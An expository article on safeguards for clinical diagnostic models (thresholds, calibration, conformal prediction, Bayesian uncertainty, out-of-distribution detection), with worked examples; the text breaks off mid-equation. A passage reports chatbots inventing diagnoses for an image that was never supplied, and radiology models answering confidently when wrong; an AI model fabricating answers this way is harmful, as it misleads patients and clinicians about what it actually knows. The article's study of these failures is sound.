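# Probability thresholds, Bayesian uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection as combined safeguards in clinical machine learning

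## Three safeguards for a diagnostic model and the failures they are meant to catch

A diagnostic model is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a scan or blood results, and returns the probability of a disease. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known diagnoses in many past cases. The finished model returns an answer for every input, including inputs it handles badly. Developers can therefore add checks that determine, for each case, whether staff use the answer or a clinician takes over.

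A hospital uses a model to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and blood tests. One patient is a man recovering from surgery, whose record is complete and similar to many in the training data. The model puts his risk at 40%, which means he probably does not have sepsis, but he does. A second patient has just arrived, and the laboratory has not yet reported her white-cell count or lactate, two values that strongly affect the model's estimate. A third is ill with a virus that did not exist when the developers gathered their data.

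Designers usually assign a different check to each case. A probability threshold guards against the routine error by making the system withhold an answer when the predicted probability is too close to even odds, as 40% is. A Bayesian uncertainty estimate measures how much the prediction varies among models that fit the training data about equally well, and it should flag the incomplete record. An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data and should flag the new disease. The central question is whether each check catches the failure assigned to it, and a related practical question is whether several checks together catch more failures than the best one alone.

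*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) divides the causes of error in machine learning generally along similar lines. The first is model fit, which covers the errors that remain even on good, ordinary inputs. The second is poor data quality, and the third is a failure of "scope compliance", which means using the model on inputs outside the population it was built and tested for. Kläs gives the example of a traffic-sign reader tested in Germany and then used on American roads.

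Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a real case of a new virus in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counting the alerts from a widely used commercial sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day; three weeks after it, 21% did. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and the patients who remained after hospitals cancelled elective surgery were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

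### From an input to a probability

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as sepsis and no sepsis. A neural network, the usual kind of classifier for images, takes in a list of numbers: the brightness of each pixel, say, or a row of laboratory values. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces one raw score *z* per class, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

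$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a raw score of 2 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis, the probability of sepsis is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 88%. The model's softmax confidence is its highest class probability.

Softmax outputs sum to 1 for any input, which leaves no probability for "neither". A pneumonia classifier given a photograph of a shoe will divide its probability between pneumonia and no pneumonia, and may strongly favor one. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that high softmax confidence therefore does not prove that the input is familiar. They add that the usual training objective rewards a higher score for the correct class but does not directly force the probabilities to match real frequencies.

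Missing data can also go unnoticed. The network needs a number for every input, so software commonly fills a gap with an average or an earlier value, and the calculation then runs as if someone had measured it. General-purpose chatbots work differently but can fail in a similar, cruder way. The National's *Patients warned off using AI chatbots for self-diagnosis as flaws revealed* (2026) describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini and Claude about a medical image that they had deliberately left out. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of 11,700 responses and declined in the rest because there was no image.

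### What abstaining buys

Abstaining means withholding the model's answer and referring the case to a person or for more data. One sepsis study, *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, used a very simple rule. The model diagnosed sepsis at a score of 0.75 or more, ruled it out below 0.25, and abstained in between. Under that rule, the surgical patient at 40% goes to a doctor, but if the model had given him 10%, the error would have gone undetected.

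Coverage and selective risk measure the trade-off in letting a model abstain. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor* (2026), two networks were right on 96.2% to 96.4% of brain MRI scans when they answered every one. When they abstained on the least certain 5%, accuracy on the rest rose to about 98.0%, a selective risk of about 2%.

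In a batch of 1,000 scans, that means 36 to 38 errors without abstention. Referring 50 scans leaves about 19 errors among the 950 answers, so the referred scans contain roughly half of all the errors. Fifty scans picked at random would contain about two. The remaining errors are silent failures, wrong answers that pass every check. The study included no unfamiliar images, so its figures apply only to routine errors, and it presents the 95% setting as a candidate rather than a validated rule.

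Abstention can also worsen a model's performance. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López (2026) tested models that label intensive-care patients with several conditions at once. Selective prediction, which means answering only the more certain cases, substantially degraded performance in some of the models. These models assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to wrong ones, especially for conditions with few examples in the data, so an uncertainty threshold would refer correct predictions and keep wrong ones.

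The fault there was poor calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities did not match observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives patients an 80% risk, 80% of them turn out to have the disease. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. This average can be low even when predictions for one rare disease are badly off, and Lechuga López found that aggregate metrics hid the problem.

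The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether its probabilities are accurate. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If every probability a model produces is halved, its AUROC stays the same, but patients with a true risk of 80% are now given a probability of 40%. A fixed threshold between those two values would classify them differently. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a review of eye imaging, therefore warns that a high AUROC does not imply safe behaviour.

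AUROC figures also need careful interpretation, because "positive" means different things in different studies. The positives are sick patients when AUROC evaluates a diagnosis, usually the model's errors when it evaluates an uncertainty score, and unfamiliar inputs when it evaluates an out-of-distribution detector. A detector can separate unfamiliar scans from familiar ones almost perfectly and still be of little use for predicting which familiar scans the model will get wrong.

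### Two kinds of uncertainty, and unfamiliar inputs

A prediction of 50% can mean that half of all such patients have the disease, or that the model has too little information to judge. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) distinguishes these two meanings. The probability itself is one measure of confidence, which is highest near 0 or 1 and lowest near 0.5. Another is the stability of that probability, meaning how little it changes when developers retrain the model on slightly different samples of past patients.

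A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as a noisy measurement or two diseases that look identical on a scan, and would remain even with unlimited training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training, and more data could reduce it. Bayesian methods appeal to developers mainly because they estimate epistemic uncertainty, which a single softmax output does not.

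The incomplete record does not fit neatly into this scheme. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, lists missing features as one reason why sick and healthy cases overlap in ways that more training examples cannot resolve. By that reasoning, the uncertainty about the woman without a lactate result is mostly aleatoric. More training records with the same gap would not settle her case, although a blood test might. If such gaps were rare in the training data, there is also epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian estimate may therefore flag her record or pass it, depending on which kind of uncertainty dominates and how the software filled the gap.

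An input is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Far-OOD inputs are plainly different, such as a knee X-ray given to a chest model. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data but differ in a way that matters, such as an otherwise normal-looking scan that shows a rare disease. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, lists uncommon lesions and images from new types of device among the inputs that can lead to wrong outputs that look reliable. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, which deals with hospital records, such errors occur because standard models extrapolate beyond their data in an uncontrolled way and can do so with confidence.

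The Bayesian estimate and the OOD detector are meant to catch some of the same failures. Kompa and colleagues expect a model that locates organs on MRI to be highly uncertain about a patient with *situs inversus*, whose organs are mirrored. If uncertainty estimates were reliably high for unusual inputs like this, a separate detector would add little.

### The order of the checks

The checks that need least from the model usually come first. Software tests whether the data are complete and readable, then whether they resemble the training data. The model runs only after these tests. The software then checks the model's uncertainty and, last, compares the predicted probability with a threshold.

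Hendrickx and colleagues describe a trade-off between filtering cases before they reach the model and checking them afterwards. A filter before the model works with any model, saves computation, and makes it clear why a case was rejected. But it has no access to the model's output, so it cannot use the model's pattern of mistakes, and in practice it catches almost only unfamiliar inputs. A check after the model can also catch ambiguous cases, but it is only as good as the confidence score it relies on.

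Kläs gives a reason to test data quality separately. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help to recognise what is in it, so training tends to discard that information, even though low resolution is a good sign that the answer may be wrong. A model trained only to diagnose correctly may therefore lack the information that a good uncertainty estimate needs.

*Fair-Eye Net* (2026), a system for the eye disease glaucoma, uses part of the sequence. It has two checks, neither of which compares the image with the training set. The first measures how sharp the image's edges are and rejects blurred images using a fixed cut-off. In the second, the network processes the image 15 times. On each pass, the software switches off a random 30% of units in parts of the network, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout that approximates a Bayesian estimate. It also flips some copies of the image.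 If the 15 outputs vary by more than a set amount, the case goes to manual examination. The developers tuned that amount on validation data to balance referrals against accuracy.

Other systems also lack an automatic scope check. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied Kläs's three-part scheme to a model that identifies blood cells, but they did not build the scope check because all their samples, from 100 healthy donors, lay within the intended scope. The diabetic eye-screening device LumineticsCore relies mainly on its users for this check. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* explained that the device, then called IDx-DR, was the first authorised in the US to give a screening decision without a clinician reading the images, and that it returned a result only if image quality was sufficient.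 The manufacturer's instructions, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, require users to exclude pregnant patients, anyone with earlier retinal surgery, and images from any camera other than the specified one. Some hospital systems, such as the sepsis system COMPOSER, do check automatically whether patient records resemble their training data.

The response to a flag depends on its cause. When LumineticsCore gives no result, its instructions call for an immediate re-test or referral. If the device still fails after eye drops have widened the pupils, the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, according to the instructions. An unreadable image can be a sign of disease, so a clinic that dropped such cases would miss some of the patients it most needs to find.

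For an incomplete or uncertain record, Kompa and colleagues suggest ordering more laboratory tests and running the model again. *A spatiotemporal state-inference framework for adaptive immunotherapy in glioblastoma*, a proposal for treating brain cancer, would put an uncertain case on hold for repeat imaging, a blood-based tumour test or a tissue sample. Repeating blood tests will not help the model with a patient whose disease was absent from its training data, and that case is best referred to a clinician. Kompa and colleagues would still allow the system to display the model's output when it abstains, with a warning that a person needs to review it.

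### From the reject option to "I don't know"

The idea of letting a model abstain began in pattern recognition as the "reject option". C. K. Chow wrote about it for character recognition in 1957, and in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections that gave rise to Chow's rule, the basis of the probability threshold. Later work added a different reason to abstain. Hendrickx and colleagues call the original kind ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model cannot recover the right answer from the features, and the later kind novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data.

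In 2021 Kompa and colleagues argued that a medical model should be able to output "I don't know", much as a physician asks a colleague for a second opinion. They looked at four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016, which detected diabetic retinopathy, skin cancer, pneumonia and tuberculosis. None of the models could abstain or came with a report of its calibration.

Practice has changed slowly since then. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review, found that one in four studies in its field reported calibration and fewer than one in five reported selective prediction. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* repeats the 2021 call and notes that most current models still cannot meet it. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration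 in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Regulators have begun to address parts of these safeguards. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that manufacturers describe their quality criteria for input data, how they chose any thresholds, and any calibration of the output.

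The option to abstain helps only if a model uses it often enough. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, a July 2026 test in which 16 AI models diagnosed 200 radiology cases and rated their confidence. Models could answer "I don't know" without penalty, but lost points for confident wrong answers. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758, although the strongest models came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence. The researchers calculated that several models would have scored much better by abstaining more often.

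## Theory: what a probability threshold guarantees

A threshold turns a probability into a decision. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and the argument for where to set it relies on the probabilities being correct.

### Chow's rule and clinical costs

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a referral costs *c*. Suppose also that *p<sub>k</sub>* is the true probability of class *k*, given everything in the patient's record. An answer of *k* is wrong with probability 1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*, so that is its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable class. The model should abstain when even that answer costs more than a referral:

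$$1 - \max_k p_k > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_k p_k < 1 - c$$

Under this rule, known as Chow's rule, a model with *c* = 0.2 refers every case whose highest class probability is below 80%. With two classes, that means every patient whose probability of disease lies between 20% and 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If *c* is 0.5 or more, a two-class model never needs to abstain, because the more likely class is wrong at most half the time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which *c* varies from case to case, which would suit a hospital where referrals cost more at night.

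In medicine, missing a disease is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the rule for any set of losses assigned to such errors. The classifier chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss, but abstains if the loss from a referral is lower still.

Suppose a missed disease carries a loss of 50, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*, the expected loss is 50*p* from clearing the patient and 1 − *p* from diagnosing disease. Clearing has a lower expected loss than referral when 50*p* < 0.5, or *p* is below 1%. Diagnosing disease has a lower expected loss than referral when 1 − *p* < 0.5, or *p* is above 50%. The model should refer everyone in between.

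| Probability of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of calling disease | Cost of referral | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.5 | Clear |
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 10% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 40% | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 80% | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Call disease |

Under these costs, the surgical patient with sepsis would have gone to a doctor even at a predicted risk of 10%. Softmax confidence alone is a poor guide when costs are unequal, because it is 95% both for a patient with a 5% risk and for one with a 95% risk. If the model answers, the lowest expected cost is 0.95 for the first patient and 0.05 for the second.

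Hospitals may struggle to measure a missed cancer and an hour of a radiologist's time in the same units. Franc and colleagues therefore analyse two other goals a hospital could set, which are to maximise coverage while keeping selective risk within a limit, or to minimise selective risk at a fixed coverage. They prove that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as explicit costs, which is to rank cases by expected cost and abstain on those above a cut-off.

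### When the probabilities are wrong

When the true probabilities are known, no other rule has a lower expected loss than a probability threshold. In practice nobody knows them, so developers use the model's estimates instead. Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024) call this the plug-in rule in *Soft Dice Confidence*. The proof that the threshold is optimal does not cover this substitution.

A calibrated model still provides a weaker guarantee. Fewer than 1% of all the patients it clears are ill, and clearing them leads to a lower average loss than referring them would.

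Suppose that 3% of the patients reported at 0.8% actually have the disease. The software still clears them, at an expected cost of 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 each, three times the cost of a referral. Among 1,000 such patients it misses 30 cases of disease, rather than the 8 expected from the reported risk. This would barely change the expected calibration error, because the gap between 0.8% and 3% is only 2.2 percentage points. A much larger gap can be harmless elsewhere, since a patient reported at 20% whose true risk is 30% gets a referral either way. Developers who use a low threshold therefore need to check calibration close to that threshold.

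Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that neural networks of the time were often poorly calibrated. The ECE was between 4% and 10% on most of their image and text datasets, and the newer, larger networks tended to be overconfident. Their explanation was that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still improve its training objective by becoming more confident. However, Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, cite later mathematical results in which calibration does not simply worsen as models grow.

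### Temperature scaling

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score *z* by a single number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. Raw scores of 2 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis give a sepsis probability of 88% at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that makes the true labels most probable on a calibration set, a group of labelled cases that the model did not train on. The network and the class it predicts stay the same. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the method cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

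Temperature scaling can go wrong on a small calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model happens to classify every calibration case correctly, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into near-certainty. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

A single temperature also cannot correct every pattern of error. In a two-class model, 50% stays at 50% at any temperature, and all other probabilities move towards it or away from it together. A temperature of about 1.39 would correct the 0.8% in the example to 3%, but it would also lower a reported 90% to 83%, which is a new error if the 90% was right. A model that underestimates everyone's risk needs an upward shift. Platt scaling, an older method, allows this by adding a constant to the rescaled score, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes two-class temperature scaling as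 Platt scaling with that constant set to zero. A single temperature also cannot correct errors that differ from disease to disease, as they did in the intensive-care models that Lechuga López tested.

The most important limit for abstention concerns the order of the cases. In a two-class model, confidence depends only on the difference Δ between the higher and the lower raw score:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

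A larger Δ gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so scaling never changes which of two patients the model is more confident about. If a hospital refers the least confident 5% of cases, it refers the same patients before and after scaling, and the same errors remain. Scaling does change which patients fall below a fixed cut-off such as 1%.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how cases rank by confidence, though rarely by much. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* The first case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and the second has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the model is more confident about the first case (57.6% against 51.2%). At a temperature of 3, it is slightly less confident about the first case (41.1% against 42.8%). Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps need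 finely balanced scores and therefore affect few cases.

### Calibration is not ranking

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in finding its errors. Suppose models A and B each classify 900 of 1,000 scans correctly. Model A reports 90% confidence for every scan. Model B reports 99% for 500 scans, of which it gets 495 right, and 81% for the other 500, of which it gets 405 right. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If doctors have time to read only 500 scans, model A's confidence scores don't help them choose which ones, and about 50 errors remain among the 500 they don't read. With model B, they can read the 500 scans with 81% confidence, which leaves 5 errors among the rest.

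Chow's rule requires the true probability for each patient given the whole record, but a calibrated model's probabilities need only be right on average among patients with the same score. Model A meets that requirement while giving easy and hard scans the same score.

Rabanser and Papernot compare real models with a perfect ranking, under which a model that is 90% accurate could answer 90% of cases without error. They attribute real models' shortfall from this ideal to several causes, including inherently ambiguous cases, a model too simple for the task, and poor ranking. A correction that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scores does not reduce the part of the shortfall caused by poor ranking. In their tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three networks but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall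 most, because averaging changes the order of the cases.

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, encountered the ranking problem with medical records. They trained 50 networks for each diagnosis and referred patients on whom the networks' votes were split. For heart attacks, referring every patient with any split sent 60% of patients to doctors. The networks agreed unanimously on the other 40%, so no cut-off on the split could catch the remaining errors. In another task, detecting whether patients had any of a list of chronic conditions, the networks made so many wrong diagnoses with high confidence that the researchers called the method "not applicable". An additional network trained to decide when to refer worked better. It referred 49% of patients and raised the F1 score on the rest from 0.70 to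 0.82. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often that set contains the right one. The guarantee does not depend on calibrated probabilities. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used version.

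Developers begin by choosing a score that is high when the model does badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. They then compute the score for each case in a calibration set. Say a chest X-ray model distinguishes pneumonia, tuberculosis and neither, and that nine calibration cases have these scores, in order:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.85

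The developers next choose an error rate α, here 20%, and use a slightly corrected quantile of the scores as the cut-off. With *n* calibration cases, the position of the cut-off score is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. A new patient's prediction set contains every diagnosis that would score 0.70 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with 90% for pneumonia, 7% for tuberculosis and 3% for neither, the set contains only pneumonia. For a patient with 55%, 35% and 10%, it contains pneumonia and tuberculosis. A simple safeguard would be to use the answer when the set contains one diagnosis and refer the patient otherwise.

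If *Y* is the true diagnosis of a new patient and *C*(*X*) is the prediction set, the guarantee is

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit also assumes that no two scores tie. The proof rests on counting. The new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the ten scores, so it falls within the lowest eight with a probability of 80%. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model makes the sets less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random selections of diagnoses, just large enough to reach the promised rate.

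Conformal coverage is guaranteed over all prediction sets together, but a safeguard acts only on sets with a single diagnosis, where the error rate can be higher. Consider a test for one disease with 90% coverage, where half the patients get the set "disease or no disease" and half get a single answer. The two-answer sets always contain the correct answer, so all the errors, which affect 10% of patients, fall in the half with a single answer. The selective risk is therefore 20%.

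The counting argument also requires the calibration cases and the new patient to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that this condition is weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent draws from the same population. Hospitals can still easily violate it. The guarantee does not hold for a model calibrated at one hospital and used at another, or for one calibrated before a new virus arrived and used afterwards.

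Even with exchangeable patients, the stated probability is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, but in practice they draw one and use it for years. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. When they calibrated on 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave conformal coverage below 85%. The expected figure is about 20%, because with 10 cases the cut-off is the highest of the 10 scores, and the chance that all 10 fall in the lowest 85% of the population's scores is 0.85<sup>10</sup>. With 200 images the problem disappeared.

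### Coverage on average and coverage for each group

Conformal prediction can reach 90% coverage overall while failing on every patient with a rare disease. If 5% of patients have the disease and none of their prediction sets includes it, 95% coverage among the other patients still gives 90% overall. The same arithmetic applies to a small hospital that contributes few cases to a shared calibration set.

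*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less extreme versions of this in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The models predicted brain and memory measurements up to four years ahead, giving a range of values rather than a set of diagnoses. Standard methods gave the highest-risk group less coverage than intended in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and measurement, although conformal coverage over all patients was as intended. In one cohort, ranges calibrated on all patients to contain the true value 90% of the time did so for 91% of men's visits but only 83% of visits by patients with severe symptoms. More data would not have closed that gap, because the sickest patients' measurements were harder to predict and a range wide enough for most people was too narrow for them.

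Calibrating each group separately removes this problem if the group is large enough. With *n* patients in a group, the highest conformal coverage that any finite range can guarantee is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a target of 95% needs at least 19 patients. Few patients in the study carried two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. When Zhong and colleagues calibrated on this group alone with a target of 95%, the ranges contained the true values only 58% of the time. They got better results by combining separate calibration with reused training cases and a minimum width taken from the whole population, but the ranges were wider. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff on hospital records, where several methods that improve conformal coverage for sensitive groups produce much larger prediction sets.

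Developers also have to decide which groups to check, since they cannot check them all. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) notes that no method can guarantee the right conformal coverage for every type of patient.

### Diseases outside the list

All these methods work with probabilities that a model divides among the diseases it knows. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show what follows when a patient may have something else. Let *q<sub>k</sub>* be the true probability of known disease *k*, and *u* the probability of a disease absent from the training data. A model that has learned its training data perfectly reports

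$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{1 - u}$$

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of a new viral disease, a 9% chance of bacterial pneumonia and a 1% chance of heart failure. A perfect model whose only classes are pneumonia and heart failure gives pneumonia a probability of 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%. Chow's rule with a referral penalty of 0.2 accepts that diagnosis, which has a 91% chance of being wrong.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. If ten known diseases are equally probable, the model gives each of them 10%, whether the chance of an unknown disease is 1% or 99%. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any fixed threshold on the highest probability, its decisions are suboptimal in some situations. Temperature scaling cannot help either, because the calibration set contains no patients with the new disease. A conformal prediction set can never include a diagnosis the model does not know. The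 optimal rule they derive extends Chow's with a measure of how unfamiliar the input is.

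## Theory: what Bayesian uncertainty adds to a probability

Training a neural network produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the same patient records about equally well. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many plausible sets and use the disagreement among those predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayes' rule assigns a probability to each possible set of weights *w*. It starts from a prior, *p*(*w*), which expresses how plausible the weights are before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, *p*(*D* | *w*), which is how probable those weights make the diagnoses in the training data *D*. Dividing by *p*(*D*) makes the results sum to 1:

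$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The result is the posterior. The prediction for a new patient *x* is the average of all the predictions, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose that only two sets of weights are possible and the prior gives them equal probability. If the recorded diagnoses are three times as probable under the first set as under the second, the posterior probabilities of the two sets are 75% and 25%. For a patient whose sepsis risk is 20% under the first set and 80% under the second, the Bayesian prediction is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%.

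A real network has millions of weights, and nobody can compute this integral exactly. Developers therefore use approximations.

### Four approximations and their cost

Monte Carlo dropout, which Fair-Eye Net uses, needs only one trained network. The software switches off random units during training, and does so again on each pass of a new patient's data through the network. If five passes put the surgical patient's sepsis risk at 30%, 45%, 38%, 52% and 35%, the prediction is their average, 40%, and the standard deviation of about 8 percentage points measures how unstable the model is.

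Each sample requires one pass through the model. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), passes beyond about 20 to 30 brought little benefit. The main weakness is that the spread depends on developers' choices, such as the share of units to switch off. *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) cites evidence that the method tends to give similar uncertainty for all inputs, including those far from the training data.

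A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) notes that ensembles often give better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout. It also warns against reusing the models from cross-validation as an ensemble, a common substitute in medical imaging. Each of those models is trained on a different part of the data, so their disagreement partly reflects which patients were in each training set. Training and running several networks takes a lot of computation, and *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, a radiotherapy paper, describes it as often infeasible when clinicians need results quickly.

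Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Gheiji and colleagues class them as non-Bayesian. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, treat each member as an approximate sample from the posterior. According to Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, members become posterior samples if developers draw the starting weights from the prior and anchor the training to it, but ordinary training does neither. Young proves that with ordinary training, in linear models with more weights than training cases, doubling the spread of the starting weights quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even with the same data.

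Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, *q*(*w*), and adjusts it during training. Usually *q* gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation that the training algorithm learns. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big]$$

The first term is small when weights drawn from *q* predict the training diagnoses well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as *q* moves away from the prior. Developers then draw weights from *q* and average the predictions, which again takes one pass per sample. Xu and colleagues used 80 passes per image. Separate bell curves cannot represent how weights depend on each other, and Blattmann and colleagues cite findings that this limitation makes the model too certain in the gaps between clusters of training data.

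The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) builds distance from the training data into the model. A Gaussian process assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, so its uncertainty grows with distance from known cases. In the simplest version, with a numerical outcome, one training patient, a prior variance of 1 and measurement noise of variance σ², the remaining variance for a new patient is

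$$1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

where ρ is the similarity between the two patients, from 0 to 1. With σ² = 0.1, the variance is 0.26 for a very similar patient (ρ = 0.9) and 0.99 for a very different one (ρ = 0.1). The training patient's outcome does not appear in the formula. In an SNGP, a neural network first condenses the patient's data, and a Gaussian process replaces its last layer. Spectral normalisation limits how far each hidden layer can stretch or distort distances, which helps to keep unlike patients apart.

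| Method | Networks to train | Work for each patient | What produces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One | One pass per sample, often 20 to 30 | Units switched off at random |
| Deep ensemble | One per member | One pass per member | Different random starting weights |
| Variational inference | One, with two numbers per weight | One pass per sample | A learned bell curve for each weight |
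| SNGP | One | One pass and a variance calculation | Distance from the training data |

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For a disease with probability *p*, it is

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

in units called nats. It is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its two-class maximum of 0.693 at even odds. If *N* ensemble members or dropout passes give the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>*, with the average *p̄*, then

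$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \text{mutual information}$$

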